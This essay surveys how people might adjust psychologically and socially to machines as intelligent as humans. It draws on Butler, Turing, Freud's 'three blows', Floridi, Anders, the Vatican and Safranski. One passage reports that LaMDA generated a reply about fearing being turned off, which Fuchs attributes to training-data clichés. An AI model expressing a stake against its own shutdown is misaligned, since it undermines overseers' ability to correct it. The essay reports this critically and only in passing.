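# Living Alongside Machines as Intelligent as Humans or More So: The Psychological and Social Adjustment

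## The claim, and how close machines are to human ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Many writers expect these machines to match capable people at most intellectual work. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of it. Engineers argue over whether and when that will happen. Historians, psychologists, philosophers and futurists have asked how people would have to change their view of themselves, and their schools, courts, workplaces and governments, once they were no longer the most capable thinkers on Earth.

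The futurist David Houle (2017) wrote in *Humanity's Psychological Disruption Relative to Artificial Intelligence* that people now alive are the "first iteration of humanity" that must adapt psychologically to "an equal or superior intelligence" on the same planet. Humans have always considered themselves the most intelligent species on Earth, and Houle thought that by 2017 this had stopped being true "to some degree". He disliked the word "artificial" because the dictionaries he checked define intelligence without mentioning humans, and dolphins and whales have it too. He suspected that people use the word to set machine intelligence apart and rank it below their own, and he expected the word to fall out of use. He ended his post by telling readers to accept the new intelligence, which he wrote "might usher in a new evolutionary step for humanity" if people face it fully.

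The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, made a similar point in a 2025 interview with WIRED when he asked how people will share the planet with a superintelligence. The Spanish newspaper La Razón reported his remarks in *Yuval Noah Harari, historiador y experto en tecnología*. He said nobody will be ready because nobody has lived through anything like it, and people will have to keep changing how they work as problems come up. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he explained why he thinks the change will affect people so deeply. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said humans believe they rule the world because they think better than anyone else on it. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many humans, and that if people go on defining themselves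 by their ability to think in words, "our identity will collapse".

Harari also pointed out at Davos that almost all religions have claimed that a non-human intelligence created them, which qualifies Houle's word "first". People have long arranged their lives around minds they believed greater than their own. An intelligent machine differs in that people built it, a company owns it, and anyone can compare its work with their own.

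### An old idea

In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, alongside the vegetable and the animal, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler described the watch, for instance, as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He warned that the subject might "humble our pride". He said he had often heard people debate which creature would succeed man as master of the Earth, and answered that people were building their successors themselves and that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

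Butler thought this might be quite comfortable. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and owners generally treat their animals kindly. The machines would also need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. But he ended by demanding war to the death and the destruction of every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it, since he offered the whole subject as a free gift to the members of the Philosophical Society. He had already raised most of the questions that later writers argue about, including whether people could still turn back if they wanted to.

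In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950), a mathematician whose work in the 1930s helped lay the foundations of computing, argued that machines might one day think and worked through the objections he expected. He called one of them "Heads in the Sand". It is roughly the view that the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing observed that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the question. Humans like to think they are superior to the rest of creation, he wrote, and would most like proof that they must be, because then they could never lose their "commanding position". He guessed that the feeling would be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

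Turing wrote that the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He was joking, but his logic was sound, because people's hating the idea that something is true is no evidence that it is false. We can still learn something about people from that reaction, which Turing took up the following year.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". He called such objections irrational, but he could see why people held them. A machine that thinks might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control, say by cutting the electricity at important moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly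 humbled". "Should" here is an older British form of "would", so Turing was predicting the feeling, not recommending it.

He also compared the prospect with that of the pig or the rat overtaking humanity, which would bring a similar "danger and humiliation". People don't worry about pigs and rats, because they have lived beside them for so long without seeing their intelligence much increase. Turing thought the machine was a nearer threat. He noted in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that speakers on the subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate. He offered none, because he believed that no such bounds could be set.

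### Injured pride and lost power

Turing's remark about the power switch shows how machines can hurt people's pride without taking away any of their power. The people in his example can stop the machine whenever they like, and it does what they want. They still feel humbled, just from knowing that something else thinks better than they do.

Harari's recent warnings describe the reverse case. In a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published in November 2026 as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*, he said that a cow knows humans exist but doesn't know that money does. No one could explain the bond market to it, although markets shape its whole life. The Romanian news site Ziare.com reported in *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide* (2026) that Harari fears AI could, within five, ten or twenty years, develop systems of finance,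 government and science beyond humanity's collective understanding. Cities would go on working, businesses might do well, and ordinary life could look normal. People who had lost their power in this way might never feel humbled.

These two problems have different remedies. A reliable off switch protects people against losing control but doesn't ease the feeling Turing described. Consolation from philosophy or religion may ease that feeling without giving people any more control. Proof that one problem is small therefore has no bearing on the size of the other.

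In practice each can lead to the other. In *What happens the day after humanity creates AGI?*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg imagines a superintelligent assistant that gives a person advice through earbuds all day. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He worries that people will come to trust the assistant over their own thinking and willingly let it direct them, although nobody planned to control them. In his story, people lose confidence in themselves first, and lose control as a result. Injured pride could also do damage in the opposite way. People who cannot bear the thought of a cleverer machine may refuse to believe in one, like those Turing described as having their heads in the sand, and so fail to prepare for it.

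### What the claim contains

Houle's short post combines three claims that need separate support: that people will have to change, that they ought to accept the change, and that it will be hard.

The prediction that people will have to adjust covers two kinds of change. Psychological adjustment is change in people's beliefs about themselves, their self-esteem and their sense of purpose. In Rosenberg's example, a man walks past a jewellery shop, and the AI assistant in his glasses reminds him that his twentieth wedding anniversary is near. It knows his wife's taste better than he does and helps him choose a present. The present is better, but he has to decide whether choosing it himself was ever part of what made him a good husband, and his wife may wonder whether it is really from him. Social adjustment is change in institutions such as schools, work, law, expertise and government. A school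 that treats a good essay written at home as proof that a pupil can write will need other proof once a machine can produce the essay, even if nobody at the school feels differently about being human. At Davos, Harari asked every leader in the room whether their country would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to hold property and go to court, and how they would prevent it if the answer was no.

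The statement that people *ought to accept* the change is advice, and facts about machines can't establish it alone. To "accept" may mean to admit that a machine does something better, which is only honesty where it is true, or it may mean to welcome the machine or to defer to its judgment over one's own. Houle does not say which he intends. He supports the advice with a hope about evolution and a musing about karma, that humanity has wiped out many species and so perhaps was due to create something that makes it unnecessary. This support is thin, and plenty of people who agree that change is coming reject the advice. Butler called for war against machines. Harari, in a talk to a Taiwanese conference that the news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *哈拉瑞示警：人類將失去理解世界的能力* (2026), did not ask for AI development to stop, but he wanted it to be more gradual, with systems resilient enough that people have time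 to find the errors. Rosenberg wants thoughtful limits on how companies deploy assistants.

The writers also predict that people will find the change hard, and they base this mostly on their own feelings. Rosenberg imagines being alone in a lift with his phone and realising that the phone is smarter than he is. He expects this discovery to hit people like a punch in the face. Yet he also reports that when he asked AI professionals whether they were mentally prepared for superintelligence, they tended to shrug and talk about jobs, misinformation and cures for disease. Rosenberg thinks they are failing to face the truth, but their reaction fits equally well with the possibility that many people will not mind very much. The one concrete observation in his essay is of deference, which is simpler than an identity crisis. He once followed his satellite navigation to the end of a dark alley although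 he could see that something looked wrong.

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion will have altered so much" that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He expected this large change to come through ordinary shifts in how people talk. A year later, he told BBC listeners that they would feel humbled. The two predictions could both be right, since someone can get used to a phrase and still dislike what it describes. But they are a reason not to assume that a large change in belief must hurt.

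### How near the condition is

All of this depends on there being an "equal or superior intelligence", a term Houle never defines. The most useful definition is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. This leaves out consciousness, as Harari does when he rates AI's command of words above that of many people and adds that "we have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything".

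Other standards are easier to meet. Turing's test was a typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling computer from human after five minutes. A machine could pass that test and still be unable to do a lawyer's or a biologist's job. Skill at a single task isn't enough either. If it were, computers would have met Houle's condition when they first beat the world's best chess players. Harari's standard, skill at putting words in order, is somewhere in between, and he thinks machines already surpass many people at it.

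Even he places machines' meeting the broader standard in the future. At the Taiwanese conference he said that AI would very probably become smarter than humans within a few years, ten at the most. Rosenberg calls this a genuine possibility "in the very near future". In 1951, Turing said only that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. None of these three individual judgments is a measurement. They justify treating the condition as unmet but near enough to plan for, though its date is unknown.

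Writers who take the prospect seriously disagree about what it would mean for people, and most hold some version of one of four positions. The first is that machine intelligence is another blow to human pride, after the three that Sigmund Freud credited to Copernicus, Darwin and his own psychoanalysis. The second is that a more intelligent machine takes away nothing that gave people their value, because human worth never rested on being the most intelligent. The third is that the danger is loss of power, and that hurt pride is a distraction from the question of who controls the machines and what the machines control. The fourth is that people will adapt as they have before, complaining for a while and then getting on with their lives.

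## The view that machine intelligence is another blow to human pride

### Freud's three blows

Turing predicted that people would feel humbled, but he didn't offer much of a theory of the feeling. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, had published one in 1917, and most later writers on machines and human pride begin with him. His paper, translated into English as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920), had the narrower aim of explaining why so many people disliked psychoanalysis. He thought the difficulty was emotional rather than intellectual, but added that the two come to much the same thing, since it is hard to understand a subject one approaches without sympathy.

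Freud's explanation starts with libido, his name for the energy of the sexual drive, which he took to include a person's whole capacity for love. An infant directs all of its libido at itself, a state Freud called narcissism. As the child grows, the libido reaches out to other people and things, but some of it always stays with the ego, the part of the mind that a person thinks of as "I". Freud compared the process to an amoeba, which pushes out parts of its body and can draw them back in. So even an adult who loves others well still has self-love that can be injured.

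Freud then moved, in one sentence, from the individual to "mankind's self-love", which he said scientific research had badly wounded three times. His German word for such a wound, *Kränkung*, is also translated as "blow" or "humiliation". He gave no argument that a species can have self-love as a person does. The claim makes better sense if it is about individuals, many of whom take some pride in being human.

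The cosmological blow came from Copernicus. People felt no movement under their feet and saw themselves at the centre of a circle wherever they looked, so they concluded that the Earth stood still at the centre of everything, and they took this position as a sign of their dominance. Freud pointed out that Copernicus was not the first to doubt that the Earth was at the centre. Aristarchus of Samos had said in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the sun, but the blow fell only when the discovery won general recognition. On that reasoning, a machine more intelligent than any human would not wound human pride until people generally believed that it was more intelligent.

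The biological blow came from Darwin, his predecessors and his collaborators. Humans already dominated the other animals, but they began to place a gulf between themselves and animals, denying them reason and claiming an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. Freud thought this conceit developed late, because young children aren't surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, and peoples with totemic religions trace their families to animal ancestors without distaste. On this account, the pride is not inborn, and people who never rested their dignity on being the only creatures that reason would have little to lose from intelligent machines.

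Historians dispute whether Copernicus and Darwin really hurt people in this way, but Freud's main interest was the psychological blow, which he called "the most painful". However humbled people are by the outside world, he wrote, they still feel sovereign in their own souls. He compared the ego to an absolute ruler who relies on his highest officials for information and never listens to the people. His patients had thoughts they couldn't drive away and impulses they disowned, and they felt as if something foreign had invaded them. The psychoanalyst had to explain that these came from a part of their own mind that had withdrawn from their knowledge and control. Freud concluded that the ego is "not master in its own house" from two claims together: people can't wholly tame their sexual impulses, and the mind works unconsciously, so the ego gets only incomplete and unreliable information about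 it.

Late in the essay, Freud gave another reason why this hurts. Philosophers before him, above all Arthur Schopenhauer, had recognised unconscious mental forces, and the public did not hate them for it. Freud thought this was because Schopenhauer made the point abstractly, while psychoanalysts proved it with material that touches each person and forces them to face it.

### From Freud to computers

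The American historian Bruce Mazlish extended this idea to machines in his 1967 essay *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which Pylyshyn and Bannon later reprinted in *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*. He described the closing of gaps rather than a series of wounds. People had believed in a break between the Earth and the heavens, then between humans and animals, then between the reasoning mind and its irrational parts, and scientists had closed each of them. Mazlish thought people still believed in a gap between humans and machines, and distrusted technology partly because they would not give up that belief. He considered the belief indefensible because humans had evolved together with their tools and scientists could use the same concepts to explain brains and computers. He advised people to accept the continuity so that they could live more easily in the industrial society they had built.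 Mazlish (1993) developed the idea at book length in *The fourth discontinuity*, subtitled "the co-evolution of humans and machines".

In Mazlish's account, people lose the boundary between themselves and machines, whether or not machines outperform them. If a person and a machine are the same general kind of thing, that would be true even if the machine were rather stupid, so this blow could have fallen in 1967 without any superintelligence.

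Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist who helped write some of the first AI programs, placed the computer after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud in his 1977 essay *What Computers Mean for Man and Society*, which is also in Pylyshyn and Bannon's collection. He thought humans were no longer the only species able to deal with its surroundings in a complex and intelligent way. He was confident that they would find another account of their place in the universe that satisfied their need for dignity and purpose, though he expected it to differ from the present one as much as Copernicus's astronomy differed from Ptolemy's. In *Prometheus or Pandora*, Simon (1981) described the belief that man alone can think as one of man's "last and most cherished illusions". He wanted some good to come of its loss, and suggested that computers could also show people how to live in harmony with nature.

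The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the sequence its best-known recent form in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), with Turing as the fourth name. In his view, people have lost their privileged position in reasoning and in handling information. He describes them as informational organisms who share an environment of information, the "infosphere", with other agents, some of them artificial. But Floridi thinks the machines succeed without understanding or intelligence, often because people have rebuilt the surroundings to suit them, much as a dishwasher cleans plates inside a box designed around what it can do. His ethical advice is that people should look after the infosphere as environmentalists look after nature.

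Benjamin Bratton, an American theorist of technology, uses the phrase "Copernican trauma" for discoveries of this kind, and he thinks AI is becoming one. He expects people to lose the assumption that human thinking is the standard for all thinking. In *Outing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) he criticised the habit of asking whether a machine can pass for a person. He thought people would learn more by using machines to see how varied thinking can be. He treats the trauma as mostly a gain in knowledge and wants people to get through it.

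Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, three researchers based in Austria, give a shorter and more hesitant version of this view in the magazine *ERCIM News*. They ask whether AI is a "metaphysical humiliation" that would end humanity's claim to be the only free and intelligent beings. Much of their case depends on machines becoming conscious. They borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that a conscious being has to choose what it becomes, and reason that this would apply to a conscious AI. They leave the question hypothetical, noting that AI lacks subjective experience in the human sense, and end by hoping that regulation and careful development can mitigate or even prevent the humiliation. This hope doesn't fit Freud's model, in which the injury comes from learning something true. Lawmakers can slow or forbid the building of a machine, but they can't remove the injury once people know that minds like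 theirs can run on a computer.

### Cognitive decentering

Cambria, Mao and colleagues make the fullest recent case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026). The six researchers include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and the psychologist Keith Oatley. Decentering is the loss of a central or top position that people believed they held, and the paper defines "cognitive decentering" as the displacement of humans from the perceived apex of intelligence. This requires only that people see machines do what they had thought only humans could do, from pattern recognition to strategy and creative work, whether or not the machines are conscious.

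They also try to avoid overstatement, disclaiming "cognitive superiority" in general and writing of strong performance on tasks under specified conditions. But after describing AI art, music and literature as beginning to rival the work of professionals, they list generative art in their conclusion among the fields of "superhuman performance". Their argument needs only the weaker claim, since humans lose their monopoly once machines can rival them.

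Cambria and colleagues call the present technology "Intuitive AI". Earlier researchers tried to build intelligence from logic, using rules for manipulating symbols. Neural networks, which loosely imitate the connections between brain cells, rely on similarity between patterns. To illustrate the difference, Cambria and colleagues ask whether it is more plausible that all cats are male and all dogs female, or the reverse. Logic can't settle the question, yet they claim that most men in Western culture find it more plausible that dogs are male and cats female, because their idea of a dog resembles their idea of a man. A neural network can make the same sort of judgment. This matters for human pride because people can no longer take comfort in the thought that computers only follow rules and that only people have hunches.

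They give two reasons why this decentering should be more disruptive than the earlier ones. It is faster, because people meet AI every day in predictive text, translation and recommendations, whereas they needed long study and reflection to absorb the findings of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. It is also more intimate, because intelligence supports people's sense of their own worth and their authority over others. Copernicus's discovery did not threaten a doctor's standing, but AI can, because that standing depends partly on her being better at diagnosis than her patients' other sources of advice. Cambria and colleagues add that machines now do what the ego, in Freud's sense, was proudest of, such as giving reasons, telling a coherent story and making plans.

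This is Freud's contrast with Schopenhauer in a new setting, and it is the strongest part of the case, because a finding hurts more when it turns up in one's own work. But daily contact could also lessen the hurt. People stop noticing what they use every day, and a person who has relied on automatic translation for years may feel nothing about it. Cambria and colleagues gathered no data on how users feel, so their observation supports the claim that people will meet the machines quickly but leaves open how much it will hurt.

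They expect two defensive reactions. One is denial, in which people call AI a mere tool and insist that "real" understanding remains untouched. In the other, which they call "catastrophic projection", people imagine AI as a rival super-agent and so project onto it their own fears of dependency and loss of control. They think both reactions protect the picture of humans as the unchallenged centre, the first by belittling AI and the second by demonizing it. They recommend instead that people treat AI as a mirror that shows how they invent reasons and avoid discomfort. They want schools to teach critical reasoning and reflection on one's own thinking, and governments to require audits of algorithms. They also write that dignity "need not be grounded in cognitive supremacy", which puts them somewhat closer than Freud to people who think nothing of value is at stake. They say it is still unclear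 how, or if, collaboration between humans and AI will work in the long run.

### Shame before the things people make

Freud's blows all destroyed illusions. The Earth had never been at the centre of the universe, and humans had always descended from other animals. Machines threaten a similar illusion if people used to believe that only humans could think. But they also threaten people's rank, which was real. Humans have been the best on Earth at proving theorems, for example, for as long as theorems have existed. A machine that proves them better would end that superiority without showing that it had been an illusion, and Freud says little in his essay about that kind of loss.

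The German philosopher Günther Anders described something closer to it in 1956, in the essay on "Promethean shame" that opens *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*). He began from a diary he had kept in California in 1942. He had gone to an exhibition of new machines with an acquaintance he calls T., who lowered his eyes and fell silent whenever one of the complicated devices started up, and who hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of having brought such clumsy hands among such refined machines.

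Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods for mankind, usually stands for the pride of the maker. Anders thought that this pride had turned into its opposite. People design every part of their products, but they themselves are born, not designed, with bodies that wear out and that no factory can replace. Next to a perfect product, they wish they had been manufactured too. They lose their standing as makers because they now judge themselves by the standards of what they have made. Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination and feelings until they could grasp what they were producing, rather than accept this loss. He would probably have found Mazlish's advice, to see oneself as continuous with machines, uncomfortably close to the problem he described.

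Anders's account fits intelligent machines well, although most of his examples were of other kinds of machine. A translator who apologises for taking two days over a text that a program translates in seconds is in T.'s position. T. accepted the machines' superiority so completely that he hid his hands. Freud's account suggests that people whose pride is hurt will refuse to believe the bad news, whereas Anders's suggests that they will believe it too readily and defer to machines even where their own judgment is good. Both could happen, in different people or at different times, but a writer who can use either account can explain almost any behaviour after the fact.

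### When disagreement counts as a symptom

Freud ended his account of the psychological blow by saying it was no wonder the ego "obstinately refuses to believe" in psychoanalysis. Any objection a critic raised would therefore confirm what Freud had said about him. The philosopher Karl Popper complained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that psychoanalysts could interpret any human behaviour as support for their theories, and that this apparent strength was really a weakness.

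Writers on AI have adopted both the argument's content and its way of explaining disagreement as a psychological reaction. In Cambria and colleagues' scheme, people who think little of AI are in denial and people who fear it are projecting, which leaves agreement with the paper as the only healthy response. Bratton's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (2024) sorts reactions to AI into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance, which makes disagreement a phase to grow out of. Cambria's scheme also fits some people badly. Floridi says that machines have no real understanding, which sounds like denial, yet he firmly believes in a fourth revolution. Hinton, who co-wrote the paper with Cambria, signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Asking whether he was projecting would reveal little about that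 risk.

Past disputes over AI show the problem with treating objections to it as wounded pride. Grabiner's (1986) historical survey, *Computers and the Nature of Man*, found that these disputes were really about human nature, which supports Freud's view. The philosophers who started them were alarmed at the idea that if a machine can think, a thinking being is just a machine. But they also gave arguments, and some of the arguments were good. In 1961 J. R. Lucas used the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a machine is such a system, that a human can stand outside it and see that the unprovable statement is true, and that the mind is therefore not a machine. His critics replied that humans can't always see this either, and whether that reply is good doesn't depend on how Lucas felt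 about machines.

Hubert Dreyfus is an even better test, because he was both right and wrong. Around 1960, AI researchers had promised that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and translate natural languages. Dreyfus pointed out with some glee that none of this had happened. He then argued that it couldn't happen, because computers can't tell the essential from the inessential. He was right that the researchers had missed their deadline, but later progress in computer chess showed that he was wrong about what was possible. His motives were presumably the same in both cases, so knowing them doesn't help us decide which of his judgments to believe.

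In the dispute over ELIZA, its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, insisted that it was only a tool. The program, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. A sentence containing the word "mother", for example, drew a request to hear more about the family. People talked to ELIZA as if it understood them, and some suggested that such programs could provide therapy cheaply. Weizenbaum knew how simple the program was and was shocked by how readily people believed in it. The users were not defending any privilege of the human mind. Weizenbaum's own objection, according to Grabiner, was largely moral. He thought that people who see each other as programmed machines will treat each other accordingly.

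Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Pat Langley developed BACON, a program that found scientific laws in tables of data, and claimed that it started from the same point as the original scientists. Around that time the psychologist Paul Meehl warned readers not to be shocked by the idea of a computer inventing theories just because it threatened the scientist's self-image. Grabiner was not persuaded by BACON, but her reasons had nothing to do with self-image. The programmers had chosen the variables in advance, so it was accurate to call BACON a tool for finding regularities. Before Joseph Black worked out his law of heat in the eighteenth century, nobody clearly distinguished heat from temperature, so deciding what to measure was most of the discovery. Likewise, she wrote that Kepler never observed the distances and periods of the planets that BACON received as data; he had to calculate them using Copernicus's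 theory.

Grabiner also saw vanity in how people who take part in a scientific breakthrough claim over and over that it has finally settled some great question about the nature of man. Freud ranked his own discovery with those of Copernicus and Darwin, and Simon announced the end of a cherished illusion based on work in a field he had helped to found. Self-love may make some people eager to announce a blow to human pride, as well as making others resist the news.

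Proponents of the view need to specify what evidence would count against it. The hurt would have to show up separately from the disagreement, for instance in people's self-esteem or in their avoiding work where they can compare themselves with a machine. It should be worse in people who pride themselves on thinking, as Turing guessed, than in those whose pride lies elsewhere. People who doubt the machine out of injured pride should go on doubting after they have seen good evidence, and should doubt less once something else has reassured them of their worth. If most people readily admit that a machine does their work better and feel no worse for it, that is evidence against the view, and proponents should not reinterpret their calm as a deeper form of denial. Cambria and colleagues propose, for another purpose, that researchers track how often people rely on AI when they are uncertain, and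 whether they defer to it too little or too much. The same measure could test this view. Too little deference among people proud of their judgment would support Freud, and too much among people ashamed of theirs would support Anders.

The best reply to the objection is that explaining people's feelings about machine intelligence was never meant to refute their arguments. Turing kept the two separate, answering the other objections on their merits and reserving consolation for the one he called "Heads in the Sand". On this reading, wounded pride explains only the strong feeling that remains when people run out of arguments. One sign of it might be that people name some ability as the mark of real intelligence, then drop it when a machine acquires it. But this can be reasonable, since a computer that played chess brilliantly and could do nothing else did show that chess was a poor test. It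 becomes suspicious when people say in advance what would convince them, get it, and then ask for something harder that they would never ask of another person.

This defence leaves a weaker claim. Someone who adopts it can drop the libido, the amoeba and the self-love of the species, and keep the ordinary observation that people suffer when they lose what they base their worth on. That observation is hard to deny, but it implies only that the hurt will depend on how many people base their worth on being cleverer than anything else, and how firmly, not that humanity as a whole is about to be wounded.

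## The view that human worth never rested on being the most intelligent

### Newton and his neighbours

Many people would say they never based their worth on being clever. In February 1809 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had sent him a book about the writings of Black authors. Jefferson had earlier published doubts about the intellect of Black people. He told Grégoire that whatever their degree of talent, it was no measure of their rights. Isaac Newton understood more than other people, he wrote, but that had not made Newton lord of their persons or property.

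The argument about Newton also applies to machines. People differ a great deal in intelligence, yet most deny that more intelligent people are worth more. A lifeguard doesn't ask which of two drowning swimmers did better at school. If worth doesn't rise with intelligence among people, then the arrival of someone more intelligent than anyone before doesn't lower anybody else's worth. On this view, a machine more intelligent than any human wouldn't lower it either, and people would still be owed everything they were owed before.

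The principle is easier to state than to live by. Jefferson enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime, and writing to Grégoire did not lead him to free any of them. His conduct doesn't make the principle false, but it suggests that agreeing with the principle is not enough to protect people.

The argument has a more awkward gap when we compare people with animals. Newton and his gardener were very close in intelligence compared with a pig, and most of us act as though people count for more than pigs because of their greater minds, or something that goes with them. Anyone who thinks that a pig's simpler mind helps to justify eating it has accepted a rule that a far greater mind could apply to us. Butler treated this idea comically in 1863, when he pictured people as the machines' horses and dogs. Defenders therefore have to do more than deny that worth rests on intelligence.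 They have to name what it does rest on, and this must belong to the least intelligent person as much as to Newton.

### The image of God

The most official statement of this view comes from the Catholic Church. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education accept that AI often produces texts and images with a speed and skill that rival or surpass people's, and that it can overtake them in fields such as medical diagnosis. They deny that this affects a person's worth, which they say comes from being created in the image of God and "remains intact in all circumstances", including those of an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. They fear that people who equate machine and human intelligence will start to value one another for the work they can do.

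An unconscious person has no working intelligence and still counts fully, so the example supports the general argument. But the note opens by calling intelligence an essential aspect of how humans are made in God's image, then names knowledge as what sets them apart from the animals. If intelligence is what makes humans resemble God, a more intelligent being should resemble him more, and worth would depend on intelligence after all. The Vatican avoids this by treating reason as part of human nature, "whether exercised well or poorly", and by counting loving, choosing and desiring as parts of reason. A man in a coma then still has a rational nature, although he can't use it. This is consistent, but it bases worth on the kind of being one is, and that kind matters because God made it so. Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept the conclusion but has no reason here to do so. The Vatican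 offers unbelievers the human rights tradition as common ground.

The note also defends human dignity by listing what machines can't do. It says AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, and that no device working solely with data can measure up to what a person learns from an illness or a simple sunset. Turing declined to offer this sort of comfort. The list also fits poorly with the rest of the note. If worth comes from God, a machine with excellent moral judgment would take nothing away from it, and the list is unnecessary. If the list matters, then human dignity depends on machines continuing to lack these abilities.

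Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. When it was presented at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, he said that the most original thing Christians bring to the discussion is the conviction that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the United States bishops' conference. He said that people also transcend any possible technical simulation of them, because God calls them to a fullness of life that they find in relationships. Because this claim covers every possible simulation, no advance in engineering could refute it, but nobody could test it either.

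Antje Jackelén, a Swedish theologian and former Archbishop of Uppsala, is less sure that such statements will console anyone. In an essay for Worldcrunch, she accepts that AI is a fourth insult after Freud's three, an "intellectual" one, but observes that humanity has coped quite well with the others. She considers some cures. People could call the machines "co-intelligence", which sounds less like a rival, insist that a language model only recombines patterns without grasping meaning, or speak of many intelligences, including artistic and moral ones, that humans combine. She then imagines being terrified of dying, with a partner too upset to help and an AI assistant whose advice feels caring. She doubts that she would care what to call it or whether it was really intelligent.

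Her example is about usefulness, and people who believe in equal worth can accept all of it. The grieving partner comforts her less well than the program does, but nobody would conclude that the partner is worth less. The partner might, however, stop feeling needed. Jackelén recommends that people hold on to relationality, transcendence, fallibility and responsibility. She doesn't explain how each would help, and fallibility is a surprising choice because machines make mistakes too. She may mean that people have to live with their mistakes and answer for them.

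### Spirit, life and feeling

The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski offers a secular version of this view in his essay *Die vierte Kränkung* (*The Fourth Blow*, 2026). He accepts that machines will beat people at many or all intellectual tasks and that this is a blow, but he thinks it was a mistake to suppose that intelligence made humans special in the first place. He thinks *Geist*, a German word that covers both mind and spirit, is what makes them special. In a podcast reported by the Austrian newspaper Krone in *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he distinguishes living spirit from dead spirit. Living intelligence, he says, has a body, and its thoughts are accompanied by moods and memories. He is content to leave mathematics and chess to machines, because human thinking in those fields resembles a machine's and machines do them better. He explains the hurt differently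 from Freud. He thinks people are dismayed to notice how mechanical parts of their own mental life, including much of their talk, have always been.

Putting mathematics under dead spirit seems harsh. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint about Safranski's book, quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who fears that children raised with AI may never know the "impossible pain and ecstatic pleasure" of solving an equation. Roy is surely right that a person can be fully alive while doing algebra. Safranski's distinction works better if it separates the experience of thinking from the result, whatever the subject. A machine could then have every theorem and still lack the experience Roy describes.

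Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, a Swiss review, lists what Safranski finds missing in AI, including feelings, a body, a will, an unconscious and fear. He is astonished at how timid people are before it, and he worries that by adapting themselves to the machine they will devalue whatever distinguishes them. The columnist in Mint reports that Safranski compares people with Nathanael in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), who falls in love with Olimpia and goes mad when she turns out to be a robot.

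As support, Safranski reprints an exchange in which ChatGPT generated a statement that it cannot suffer, marvel or die. This is poor evidence. In 2022, when a Google engineer asked the language model LaMDA what it was afraid of, it generated a reply about a very deep fear of being turned off. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs recounts this in *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, published in The New Atlantis, and remarks that such a fear is a science fiction cliché that was in LaMDA's training data. ChatGPT's statement presumably also comes from its training.

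Fuchs gives a reason for what Safranski mostly assumes. He thinks feelings such as hunger, fear and pain arise from an organism's constant effort to stay balanced and alive. A computer has no life to preserve, so he concludes that it can only simulate fear, because "only what can die can fear." He wants a humanism in which people distinguish themselves from machines as living beings and so have no need to compete with them, and he is willing to give up the old idea of humanity as the crown of creation. But his theory also covers mice, which live, feel and die. To explain why humans alone are responsible for the Earth, he says that only they are capable of freedom and self-determination. This argument again depends on a capacity, and a defender of machines could ask whether a machine might acquire it.

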